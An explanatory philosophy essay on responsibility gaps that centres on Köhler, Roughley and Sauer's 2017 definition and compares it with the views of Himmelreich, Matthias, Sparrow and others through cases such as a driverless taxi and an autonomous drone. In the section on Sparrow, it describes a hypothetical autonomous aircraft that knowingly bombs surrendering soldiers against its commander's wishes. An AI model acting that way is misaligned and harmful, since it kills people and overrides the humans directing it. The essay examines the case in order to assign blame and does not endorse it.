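# Köhler, Roughley and Sauer on when responsibility gaps arise, and whether AI meets their conditions

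## Accountability, fittingness and harm done by machines

In the ethics of technology, a responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to call for blaming someone, but it is not fitting to blame anyone for it, or not as much as the harm seems to call for. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the idea in 2004, with learning machines in mind that are partly outside human control. Whether such gaps exist is still disputed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI does not create one, and Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, finds an abundance of responsibility where others find a gap. A 2017 chapter by the philosophers Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer addresses the prior question of what would have to be true for a gap to arise.

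Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger across a city when a sheet of plastic blows over the road. The taxi's software learned to steer from recordings of human driving, and no engineer wrote it a rule about plastic. The taxi treats the sheet as an obstacle, swerves into the cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's leg. The developers had tested the system for years without seeing anything like this, the taxi firm had kept the car in good order, and the passenger was reading. Nobody intended or expected the injury. Whom may the cyclist blame?

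### Cause, liability, answerability, accountability

The taxi is to blame in the sense in which a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour or a cat for a broken vase. In these examples, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), "to blame" identifies a cause without reproaching anyone. A person can also cause harm without deserving blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it does not follow that anyone should blame them.

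Legal liability is a separate question about who must pay or face a penalty. Many legal systems make a manufacturer compensate people injured by its defective products, even if no one at the company was careless. So the cyclist might collect a large sum from a firm in which every employee had behaved well. The payment would settle liability but wouldn't answer her original question.

She might also want an explanation. A person is answerable for something when they owe others an explanation or justification of it, whether or not they are to blame. The taxi firm's chief engineer plausibly owes the cyclist an account of why the car swerved, even if the account clears everybody. (Philosophers use this word in several ways. David Shoemaker, for one, ties answerability to the judgments of value behind a person's conduct.)

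Köhler, Roughley and Sauer are concerned with responsibility in the sense of accountability. Someone is accountable for an outcome when others may fittingly blame, praise or sanction them for it. The 2021 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts how the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished accountability from attributability in 1996. An act is attributable to a person when it shows what they value, and observers can note this as they might any other trait. Holding the person accountable also involves making demands on them and treating them worse if they fail to comply, which raises questions of fairness that merely describing them does not. A responsibility gap is a gap in accountability, so an insurance payout or a frank technical report would not fill it.

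### Fitting blame and useful blame

Blame is fitting when what the person is and did warrants it. This is a narrower question than whether blaming them would do any good. Similarly, laughing at the boss's joke may help someone's career without making the joke any funnier.

Some philosophers have tried to do without the distinction. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is just to ask whom a punishment or reward would influence in the right way, and J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in 1961. On this approach blame is a tool for steering future conduct, which has an obvious appeal after an accident, when people mostly want to prevent another. But if public fury at the taxi firm's chief executive would frighten every rival into better testing, that would be a reason to rage at her whether or not she had done anything wrong. The same encyclopedia entry notes that aiming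 at good consequences can, in exceptional cases, give grounds for treating people as blameworthy who are known to be innocent, and critics have pressed this objection hard. Conversely, if Nero burned Rome, he is still a fitting object of blame even though blaming him will not improve his behaviour.

The best-known statement of the complaint is in Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a British Academy lecture on whether blame could survive the discovery that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything people do. His "optimists" think it could, because blame and punishment regulate behaviour effectively. His "pessimist" replies that this is "not even the right sort" of basis for these practices as people understand them, and Strawson agrees that the reply shows a gap in the optimists' account.

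More recent writers have appealed to consequences again, but in a different way. Manuel Vargas justifies the whole practice of holding people responsible by arguing that it helps make them better moral agents. Individual verdicts can still depend on what each person did. Derk Pereboom goes further and denies that anyone deserves blame in the usual sense, though he would keep some blaming to protect victims and repair relationships. The taxi poses no special puzzle for such a sceptic, since no one deserves blame for an ordinary road accident either. Responsibility gaps worry people who think that blame is often fitting and fear that machines will cause harms for which no one can fittingly be blamed.

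Blame can also be natural without being fitting. The cyclist may well shout at the taxi or kick it, and most people would understand, but few would conclude that the taxi deserved it.

### Resentment, indignation, gratitude

Strawson instead offered the optimist a description of how people respond to one another, and he called these responses reactive attitudes. He observed that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt just as much as if they did it out of contempt, but I will generally resent them strongly only in the second case. Similarly, people feel gratitude towards someone who meant to help them, but not towards someone whose plans happened to benefit them.

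For Strawson, resentment is a reaction to the attitude that an injury displays, and it rests on a demand that other people show us a reasonable degree of goodwill. Indignation is the same reaction felt on behalf of somebody else, as when a bystander sees the cyclist lying in the road. People feel guilt when they have failed to meet the demand themselves.

Philosophers disagree about whether blame is one of these emotions. R. Jay Wallace thinks that a person who blames must feel something. George Sher disagrees and gives the example of Nero, whom people blame without feeling angry. This dispute needn't be settled here, because both views raise much the same question about fittingness, which is whether the person's conduct warrants the response, whatever that response consists of. But the dispute does affect how much seems to be missing when no one is a fitting target. In *Responsibility Gaps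 and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon suggest that the importance of the reactive attitudes is one of the key open issues in the debate over gaps.

The cyclist's leg hurts as much as it would if a furious driver had swerved at her on purpose. She could then have directed her resentment at the driver. With the taxi, she has to look for a person whose attitude towards cyclists was at fault. A developer who had seen the car do this in testing and released it anyway would be such a person. The idea of a responsibility gap is compelling here because the case includes no such developer.

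### Agency, control and knowledge

Accounts of accountability differ, but most require three things of a person. The first is moral agency, the general capacity to grasp moral considerations and act on them. A three-year-old who releases the handbrake of a parked car and causes a crash is not to blame for it, because a child that young lacks this capacity.

A person also needs control. If a driver's well-kept brakes fail without warning, people do not blame her for where the car ends up. It is harder to say what control consists of. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt challenged the obvious answer, the ability to do otherwise, with an example. Jones is considering some act. Black wants him to do it and stands ready to interfere with his thinking if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems responsible for it because he did it entirely on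 his own. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded from such cases that accountability needs only "guidance control", which a person has when the process behind their action is their own and responds to reasons in an intelligible pattern. A hypnotised person lacks it because they would act the same way whatever reasons there were.

All that concerns control over one's own actions. The taxi raises the looser question of control over what happens afterwards, sometimes much later and far away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) says that people usually hold a person responsible only if that person had "some control" over the outcome. Much of the argument about machines is over how much control is enough. The entry lists freedom from compulsion as a separate requirement, under which a cashier who empties the till at gunpoint would not be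 responsible, though one can also treat compulsion as a failure of control.

Another condition is knowledge, which covers what a person could reasonably have foreseen as well as what they did foresee. The person with the switch has a good defence because they had no reason to expect an explosion. "I didn't know" is a weaker defence for someone who ought to have known. What people ought to know changes with experience. The encyclopedia's entry on computing describes a programmer who released one of the early computer worms, a program that copies itself, as an experiment. It spread far faster than he had expected. At the time one could seriously ask whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept his excuse today. Similarly, the taxi's developers have a much better defence after the first swerve than they will have after the tenth.

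According to Kiener, people fear responsibility gaps because the best-performing AI systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand, so those around them may fail both the control condition and the epistemic (knowledge) condition.

### Excuses, exemptions and degrees

Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea, which philosophers, following Watson, now call excuses and exemptions. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" are excuses, while "He's only a child" is an exemption. A colleague who deletes a week of your work because somebody else mislabelled the folder has an excuse. You stop resenting her for the deletion, but you still expect consideration from her, and you will resent her if she does it tomorrow out of spite. If your two-year-old nephew deletes the work by hitting the keyboard, he is exempt. Resentment was never the right response to him.

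Strawson called this second stance the objective attitude. To take it is to see someone as a being to manage, train or cure. One can be fond or afraid of such a being, but can at most pretend to quarrel with it. Philosophers disagree about where exemption begins, even for adults. Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, a dictator's son who grew up to be as sadistic as his father and cannot fully see what is wrong with torture. She thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible. T. M. Scanlon and others think his cruelty is his own and that he is open to blame for it. In the taxi case, the developers who say that no test could have revealed the fault are offering an excuse, while a bystander who says "it's only a machine" is claiming an exemption for the car.

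Accountability also comes in degrees. Suppose one driver clips a parked bicycle because a wasp has just landed on her face, and another does it after reading messages for half a mile. Both might owe the owner a new wheel, but the second is much more to blame. Partial incapacity matters too. Strawson remarks that people resent an injury less when the person who caused it was under abnormal strain.

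How much someone is to blame may also be independent of how much harm they did. Suppose two assassins have the same motives and the same aim, but only one kills his target, because a bird flies into the path of the other's bullet. Michael Zimmerman holds that the killer is responsible for something more, namely a death, but not to any greater degree. Defenders of "moral luck" hold that the killer is more blameworthy. If Zimmerman is right, the size of a disaster is a bad guide to how much blame any one person can bear for it.

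The Therac-25 is a similar case. This computer-controlled radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the accidents and found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of the first reports. They judged it hard to blame any single person, since each person's failing might not have been fatal without the others. Many people had still done something wrong, whereas in the purer case of the driverless taxi, the cyclist can't point even to a collection of small faults.

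### The 2017 chapter

Köhler, Roughley and Sauer published their account, *Technologically Blurred Accountability?*, in November 2017. It is the fourth chapter of *Moral Agency and the Politics of Responsibility*, a volume dated 2018 and edited by Cornelia Ulbert, Peter Finkenbusch, Elena Sondermann and Tobias Debiel. Most of the book is about world politics, with chapters on the UN Security Council, supply chains and peacebuilding. In the introduction, Sondermann, Ulbert and Finkenbusch use "politics of responsibility" to mean how and why relationships of responsibility emerge, develop and change in fields where states, companies and other actors contest who owes what to whom. They include technology because devices now shape what people can do. They accept that such systems can weigh options towards a goal, but deny that the systems have good or bad intentions, which they attribute to the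 humans who install and use them.

The editors placed the chapter in a part of the book devoted to challenging traditional notions of moral agency and responsibility, but Köhler, Roughley and Sauer defend what their subtitle calls "the robustness of our everyday conceptual scheme". They mean the ordinary rules, such as those about children, brakes and mislabelled folders, by which people already judge who is accountable, for what and how much. They define a responsibility gap by reference to those rules and argue that technology's part in causing harm does not show that the rules break down.

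## The definition and what each clause requires

On page 54 of the volume, Köhler, Roughley and Sauer state what must be true of a situation for it to contain a responsibility gap. Let φ be some action or outcome.

(1) It seems fitting to hold some person or persons to account for φ, to a certain degree D.

In addition, either (2.1) or (2.2) must hold:

(2.1) Nobody is a candidate whom others could fittingly hold to account for φ.

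(2.2) Some candidates appear accountable for φ, but on the everyday understanding, the degree to which it is fitting to hold each of them to account does not match D.

In the driverless taxi case, φ is the cyclist's broken leg, D is the amount of blame the injury seems to warrant, and the candidates include the developers, the taxi firm, the passenger and the car.

The definition requires (1) and either (2.1) or (2.2). Let f(x) be the degree to which it is fitting to hold x to account for φ, with f(x) = 0 for anyone who is not a fitting candidate at all. Then (2.1) means that f(x) = 0 for every x. If "appear accountable" is read as "are accountable to some degree", (2.2) means that f(x) is above zero for at least one x, but the values don't match D. D is above zero whenever (1) holds, so a complete lack of candidates is the extreme case of a mismatch, and a single clause could have covered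 both. Keeping them separate is still useful because they take different amounts of argument. Establishing (2.1) requires ruling out every candidate, whereas (2.2) requires only showing that the remaining candidates are accountable to the wrong degree. A further problem is how to compare several people's degrees with a single D.

Condition (2.2) is easy to overlook. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a report on how much risk AI assistants should take on behalf of their users, quotes the conditions in full but introduces a gap as an outcome for which "no agent seems to bear any responsibility". That describes only the extreme case. Da Silva (2024) observes in *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, that many philosophers use this "no one" language even though their own leading examples include people who are partly responsible. He thinks the mismatch in (2.2) is the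 real worry, and credits Köhler, Roughley and Sauer with introducing that view.

### What "blurring" means

Köhler, Roughley and Sauer use "blurring" as a general word for what technology might do to accountability, and treat a responsibility gap as one specific form of it. They hold that the idea of a gap presupposes facts about who is accountable. Suppose a driver knocks down a cyclist at night and drives off, and the police never find him. Nobody knows whom to blame, but the driver is still to blame, so there is no gap. There is also no gap when forty people write a program and keep no record of which of them carelessly wrote the faulty line. In both cases accountability is blurred because people don't know who is to blame, whereas a responsibility gap would remain even if everyone knew all the facts.

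The mismatch in a gap is between the accountability that the outcome seems to call for and the accountability that everyday rules allow people to assign. It is normative because both sides concern what is fitting. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer say, in a phrase Da Silva quotes, that the usual accounts of responsibility in a gap lack "resources to say what should appropriately be said".

### Earthquakes and burning barns

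Suppose an earthquake destroys a well-built house in a town that had prepared as carefully as anyone could expect. Nobody is a fitting candidate for blame, so (2.1) holds. But there is no responsibility gap, because clause (1) fails: it does not seem fitting to hold anyone to account for an earthquake. Without clause (1), every natural disaster would create a gap. Now suppose the house fell because the builder had left out half the steel. It then seems fitting to hold someone to account, but the builder is an obvious candidate, so again there is no gap.

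The definition in Naumov and Tao's *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* has no counterpart to (1). They define the gap as the set of outcomes of a group's decision procedure for which no single agent is individually responsible. This suits their aim of finding the procedures that never produce such outcomes. (They prove that, with perfect information, these are exactly the procedures they call "elected dictatorships".) But the gap can include outcomes nobody minds as well as disasters. If a committee votes to paint a corridor green and no single member is responsible for the colour, that outcome belongs to the gap even if nobody objects to it.

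Clause (1) requires only that accountability *seems* fitting, and leaves open to whom. A homeowner who has lost everything in a storm may well look for someone to hold responsible. Da Silva finds this understandable but says all parties to the debate would call it unreasonable. He therefore wants the intuition that someone should be responsible to be "robust" and, plausibly, justified.

What people know also matters. Suppose lightning burns down a barn, but the whole village is sure that somebody set it alight. It seems fitting to everyone to hold someone to account, and no one is a fitting candidate. Read literally, (1) and (2.1) are both true, yet this isn't a responsibility gap, because the villagers are just wrong about the facts. Da Silva says that the 2017 conditions state what is necessary for a gap, and that Köhler, Roughley and Sauer do not clearly aim to say what is sufficient.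 The barn case is a good reason not to read the conditions as sufficient, unless (1) requires that holding someone to account still seem fitting once people know what happened.

### Two drivers and a ferry

A drunk driver runs over a pedestrian because, when he sees her, his reactions are too slow for him to stop. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, use this familiar case to show how blame can be indirect. The driver is to blame because he could have prevented the accident earlier, by not getting into the car drunk. So (2.1) is false, because he is a fitting candidate for blame and nothing suggests that he deserves less of it than the accident calls for. Someone who looked only at the last seconds might miss this and conclude that he lacked control and had an excuse, and that no one else was a candidate either.

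Someone can be indirectly to blame for a harm without having directly caused it. If you sabotage someone's car, you may be to blame for her crash. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also describe a factory where the safety officers and managers fail to put in crucial protections, and a machine injures a worker. The operators on duty have an excuse, because the protections were not their job, but the safety officers and managers do not. Claim (2.1) is therefore a strong one, because it covers everyone who contributed to the outcome at any earlier time. In the taxi case, it covers whoever chose the training data, whoever approved the car for the road and whoever decided how much testing was enough.

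Köhler, Roughley and Sauer compare the drunk driver with a sober one who has not been careless but has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. Neither she nor anyone else is to blame. Here (2.1) is true, but the demand for accountability should lapse once people learn about the sun, much as it should for the villagers once they learn about the lightning. If it does, (1) is false and there is no gap.

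The reason for including (2.2) is clearest in a disaster where individuals bear only a little blame. Da Silva recounts the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy in its checks and management, but the courts could not identify individuals whose fault was serious enough to justify what seemed an appropriate penalty. If a gap required that nobody be responsible at all, one clerk who was slightly at fault would be enough to rule it out. Clause (2.2) takes the clerk's fault into account but still allows for a gap, because that fault may fall well short of D.

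### Himmelreich's drone

Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) describes a case that looks much more like a gap. A commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone comes across a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender, misclassifies them as legitimate targets, and bombs them without any human having approved the strike.

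It seems fitting to hold someone to account for these deaths, and it still seems fitting as one learns more about the case. The drone is not a fitting candidate, since Himmelreich treats it as a "merely minimal agent", which can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be responsible for what it does. The commander did not choose the target. If the commander had no control over the bombing, and nobody else is a fitting candidate, then (1) and (2.1) are both true and the case contains a responsibility gap.

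Himmelreich rejects the assumption about control. On his account, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is some order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if the commander gave it and not otherwise. The commander may well lack this control over whether these particular soldiers die, because in some similar situations the drone would have recognised the surrender and held its fire. But the commander controls whether there is a risk of wrongful harm, because the risk is present if the drone goes on patrol and absent if it stays in the hangar. The argument applies only where the commander has a real choice about deploying the drone. Himmelreich thinks that control over the risk is enough to ground part of the commander's responsibility, and that the argument for a gap therefore fails.

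The answer depends partly on what φ is. If φ is the risk the patrol posed to people in the region, the commander is an obvious candidate. If φ is the deaths, we must also get from control over a risk to accountability for the resulting harm. Most people readily take that step for the drunk driver, who did not control exactly whom he would hit. They may hesitate to take it for a commander who had good evidence that the drone was reliable and sent it out for a good reason. φ has to stay the same throughout, so finding someone who is accountable only for the risk does not close a gap in accountability for the deaths.

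Even if Himmelreich is right, he has refuted only clause (2.1). Clause (2.2) could still be met, because a careful commander may be only slightly accountable for the deaths.

### Can blame be fitting if it fits nobody?

Without the word "seems", the definition would contradict itself for gaps of the (2.1) kind. If it is fitting to hold someone to account for the bombing, there must be a person whom it is fitting to hold to account, because of what that person is and did. But under (2.1), there is no such person.

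The word "seems" removes the contradiction, since things can seem to be what they aren't. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, even to someone who has measured them. The drone case might be similar. It may still seem to people that someone ought to answer for the deaths, even when they know all the facts and agree that neither the drone nor any human is a fitting candidate. In the burning barn case, by contrast, that appearance should go away once the villagers hear about the lightning.

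But if, as this solution says, the demand for accountability is an illusion, then nothing is missing in the drone case, just as nothing is wrong with the two lines. The soldiers' deaths would be terrible and nobody's fault. People who worry about responsibility gaps usually think that accountability really is called for and that nobody can properly be held accountable. Yet if the appearance in (1) is correct, the contradiction threatens to return.

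One way out is to distinguish two things that (1) might mean. "The village needs a doctor" can be true even if there is no doctor within two hundred miles, because it doesn't mean that the village needs a particular doctor. Similarly, it might be fitting that someone should answer for the bombing even if there is no particular person whom it is fitting to hold to account. On this reading, (1) could be true, and not merely seem true, at the same time as (2.1). But something about the event would have to make it true, such as the fact that soldiers who were trying to surrender died, because by hypothesis there is no person whose characteristics and actions could do so. "Fitting" would then have a different basis in (1) than in (2.1), and one would need a separate argument that events can warrant a demand that someone answer for them.

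Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think this problem makes the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, even though no human being can be blamed for it. By "artificial agents" they mean organisations as well as machines, though they mostly assume that machines, unlike organisations, are not fit for blame. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it. But there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it, a principle they cite from the philosopher Bart Streumer. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it, and the two halves of the definition cannot both be true.

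Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list the 2017 chapter among the works they discuss, but their definition omits its word "seems". With that word restored, their argument fails at the first step, because if blame merely seems fitting, it follows at most that there seems to be a reason to attribute it. This answers the charge that the 2017 conditions are incoherent. It does little damage to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's own position, though, because they say their target is the idea of a real shortfall in responsibility, and everything they believe is compatible with the mere appearance of one.

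A more ambitious reply concerns the word "can". In the ordinary sense, people can blame the commander whether or not he deserves it, just as they can blame the weather, so it is false that no human being can be blamed. Presumably Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mean that no one can *fittingly* be blamed. The crucial premise then becomes that there is a reason to ascribe blame only if there is a fitting target for it. Defenders of gaps deny something very close to this, and a principle about what it is possible to do does not obviously establish it.

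They could answer that there is reason only to blame a fitting target, which nobody can do if none exists, so the principle about possibility applies after all. This seems right as far as it goes. The defender's best option is then to give up the claim that the demand is a reason to blame anyone now. If a village has no doctor, nobody there has a reason to go to the surgery this afternoon, but people had a reason to recruit a doctor last year and have a reason to regret that they didn't. Similarly, the deaths of the surrendering soldiers might be a reason to regret that no one was in a position to answer for the strike, and to arrange things differently next time. On this view, a responsibility gap is coherent and may matter a good deal, but it does not mean that anyone ought to blame someone but cannot.

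Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why gaps seem to exist. They say people move too quickly from "something terrible happened" either to "blame is fitting", forgetting that the harm may have been an accident, or to the conclusion that no one is to blame, forgetting about indirect blame. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) had already argued that every harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless or one for which designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame.

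Köhler, Roughley and Sauer are also sceptical about technological gaps, but not because they think the concept is confused. To apply their conditions, one has to examine the kinds of case in which a gap might arise. If Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's argument succeeds, this would be unnecessary, because no case could involve a gap.

### A definition without "seems"

Himmelreich wrote in 2019 that he knew of no definition of a responsibility gap in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. He proposed one that applies if and only if

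- a merely minimal agent does x,
- no one is responsible for x, and
- had a human person done x, that person would be responsible for it.

The drone case meets all three conditions if the commander and the other humans are not responsible. An earthquake does not qualify because it isn't an agent of any kind. The drunk driver case does not qualify either, because the driver is responsible.

Himmelreich's definition avoids the puzzle about consistency without relying on appearances. It implies only that blame would be fitting in a hypothetical case with a human in the machine's place, which is consistent with blame not being fitting in the actual case. Da Silva finds it plausible that this definition was the first set of necessary and sufficient conditions for a responsibility gap.

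But the two definitions give different results for animals. Suppose a bear kills a hiker in a remote forest, even though the hiker and the park rangers had taken every sensible precaution. This is a responsibility gap on Himmelreich's definition, because the bear is a minimal agent in his sense, no one is responsible for the death, and a human who had done the same would be responsible. It isn't one on the 2017 conditions, because it does not seem fitting to hold any person to account for what the bear did. Himmelreich accepts in a note that his definition seems too broad for this reason, and says that this raises the question of why responsibility gaps are a moral problem, if they are.

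The 2017 verdict on the bear is more natural, but it leaves the hard part to judgment, which is deciding when it seems fitting to hold someone to account. The obvious reason this seems fitting for the drone's strike but not for the bear's attack is that people built the drone and sent it out. Clause (1) is compatible with that reason but does not state it.

The definitions may also disagree about the ferry, but in the opposite direction. If some of the company's employees were responsible for the sinking to a small degree, Himmelreich's second condition, that no one was responsible, fails. A gap is still possible under (2.2) of the 2017 conditions. This is less of an objection to Himmelreich, who says he is describing "one important kind" of responsibility gap.

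Suppose that a careful human driver had seen something large and pale blow across the road, swerved by reflex and hit the cyclist. Many people would excuse her. If they are right, the taxi case fails Himmelreich's third condition and is not a gap on his definition, since a human in the car's place would not have been responsible either. The 2017 conditions require no comparison with a human driver. Under them, someone could hold that the injury calls for more accountability when a company has put thousands of identical cars on the road and had years to prepare them, yet no one at the company is a fitting candidate.

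Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject the comparison with humans altogether, calling it "the anthropomorphic mistake". They say that if a machine lacks moral agency, it is better compared to a young child, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a young child causes harm and no one else is at fault. This is a little unfair as a criticism of Himmelreich's definition, because he doesn't infer that the drone deserves the blame a human would deserve. But it is a fair challenge to anyone who uses the comparison to show that something is wrong. When a bear kills a hiker, there may be nothing wrong with blaming no one, even though a human who did the same would have been to blame.

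### Proposals to replace the concept

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the traditional debate is too narrow, and that AI threatens at least four kinds of responsibility. Only their "culpability gap" is close to the gap that Köhler, Roughley and Sauer define. It arises when people have a legitimate excuse for a harm because an AI system has made it harder to predict or control what happens. Their "moral accountability gap" and "public accountability gap" concern explanations. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis she reached with software, and citizens may be unable to find out why a public agency decided as it did. These are gaps in answerability, as the word was used in the taxi case, and they can exist even when there are enough people to blame. The "active responsibility gap" exists when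 the people who design or use a system are not sufficiently aware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it.

All four are worth worrying about, but Da Silva objects to treating them as parts of one phenomenon, since solving the others would leave the mismatch in place. For example, software that could explain its decisions might help the citizens without addressing culpability. He adds that one could rewrite the 2017 conditions for answerability. The first clause would then concern whether it seems fitting to demand an explanation from someone, and the rest whether anyone owes one.

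Veluwenkamp and Hindriks change the subject more thoroughly, arguing that people should worry about "control gaps". An agent has a control gap when its actual causal control is less than the moral control that it ought to have, or at least to imitate. Moral control is roughly the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, and a machine without this ability could still behave as if it had it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks tie the required level of control to risk, so an agent has a control gap exactly when it exposes others to risks that are morally unacceptable for that type of agent. A drunk driver, unlike a sober one, has a control gap. The standard may be stricter for a machine than for a human. Moral agents have a duty to close their own control gaps, and the people who design, make and regulate machines have a duty to close the machines' gaps, through means such as safety engineering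 and meaningful human control.

Unlike a question about blame, this applies before anyone gets hurt. The taxi's developers should find out how often the car swerves at harmless objects and whether that rate is acceptable. If it is, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would class the cyclist's injury as a blameless accident. A defender of responsibility gaps can agree that the risk was acceptable and still hold that someone should have to answer for the injury. So the idea of a control gap does not settle the original dispute, though it may be the better one for an engineer or a regulator to work with.

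Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, reviews the definitions in the literature, judges the current concept defective and proposes two successors. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a "control misalignment" is a fault in how control is distributed. He recommends them partly because they offer better guidance for developing and overseeing artificial agents. The first covers the hit-and-run driver and the program with forty authors, which Köhler, Roughley and Sauer's conditions leave out. But it would not cover the purest version of the taxi case, in which investigators have established what everyone did and found nothing to blame them for, because there is no culprit to identify. Control might be badly distributed in that case, but if it is not, neither new concept would apply.

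## The case that no one is a fitting candidate

Control was also central to the first argument for responsibility gaps. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for the things they use. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode and so the man had no chance to guard against it. Matthias thinks that users learn what a device will do from its instructions, which for a candle are just common knowledge, and that this transfers control, and responsibility with it, from maker to user. By control he means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives based on them, so his notion already includes some foresight.

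Sometimes nobody has enough control over an outcome to be responsible for it. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a Mars rover by radio. There is a sandstorm, the signal takes twenty minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. He says that nobody is responsible and that society as a whole bears the losses from such accidents. He worries that learning machines will make this lack of control common in hospitals, offices and homes, where blaming people anyway would be unjust.

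### How makers lose control

A programmer who writes every line of a program can find any error in it, and the error is always the programmer's own. A neural network instead learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units, and it contains no list of rules that anyone could read. Its makers can run test cases and see its outputs, but Matthias says they cannot look inside to see what it has learned or failed to learn.

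Some systems also keep learning by trial and error after installation. Their makers can't remove all the errors, because the systems learn by making them. Matthias's example is software that runs the lifts in a tall office building and adapts to the traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may have a mathematical proof that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait, because the software had changed its own settings by then. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for the wait, though he allows that it might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

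But the manufacturer surely knew that some passengers would have a long wait. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic, such as 97 per cent of lifts performing close to their best, does not help decide who is responsible, because it is no guarantee against errors. This seems hasty, since a rough sense of the odds is enough to make a drunk driver blameworthy. If the lift manufacturer is not blameworthy, it is probably because running lifts this way is a reasonable risk.

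### The lung cancer case

The most serious of Matthias's examples is a program that learned to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. It would be useful in places without an experienced pathologist, such as remote rural areas. The program is very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it produces more false alarms. Suppose it diagnoses lung cancer in a healthy woman. She may give up her job and spend her savings before anyone finds the mistake.

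Matthias thinks she cannot justly blame the programmer if the program's limitations were clear beforehand. No diagnostic program or doctor is infallible, and the programmer rightly preferred the less dangerous kind of error. A pathologist could have checked the diagnosis and taken responsibility for it, but the program is meant for places that have no pathologist. In cases like this, Matthias writes, nobody "has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them.

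The example is persuasive, but not quite for the reason Matthias gives. It would work even if the program stopped learning once in use. The programmer also knowingly accepted more false alarms, and the only thing they couldn't foresee was which patients would get them. The programmer escapes blame because the trade-off was a good one. That is a respectable reason to say that no one is to blame, but it has little to do with AI, since a blood test with a known rate of false alarms would raise the same question.

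### Sparrow's war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that nobody could fairly answer for a war crime by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. His example resembles Himmelreich's drone case, except that the autonomous aircraft doesn't bomb the soldiers by mistake. It knows they want to surrender and has reasons for bombing them, though bad ones. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the aircraft does it.

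Sparrow first considers the programmers, who would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. More importantly, he thinks that an autonomous system can by its nature make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

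The commander who deployed the weapon is a more promising candidate. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells may land in the wrong place and is responsible if they do. Sparrow agrees that this precedent covers weapons that are merely unpredictable, including the autonomous weapons of 2007. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it. Sparrow holds that at some point blaming the commander for its choices is no longer fair.

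The programmers' warning weakens this argument because it clears them by passing responsibility to the commander, who can then hardly plead ignorance of the risk. So the commander's defence has to rest on lack of control. Sparrow supports that defence with the general principle that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This principle is too strong as it stands, because someone who hires a contract killer is responsible for the murder even though the killer acts freely. A defender could reply that the client wanted the victim dead, while Sparrow's commander did not want anyone to bomb prisoners.

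The last candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that to be morally responsible is to be an appropriate target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but on his view none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. Its suffering would also have to matter to us as a person's does, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged a robot if we punished it by mistake. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. If they did, sending them to war in place of soldiers would no longer spare anyone, since losing a robot would be as bad as losing a soldier.

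Sparrow uses child soldiers to explain how a machine could be independent enough to clear its commander of responsibility but not independent enough to be responsible itself. Child soldiers make real decisions, which their commanders do not fully control, yet they don't understand the moral significance of what they do well enough to deserve punishment. The comparison shows that such a middle position is possible, but it is less helpful for defending the commander. Most people would blame a commander who sent children into battle for the killings that followed, and would blame him more because they were children.

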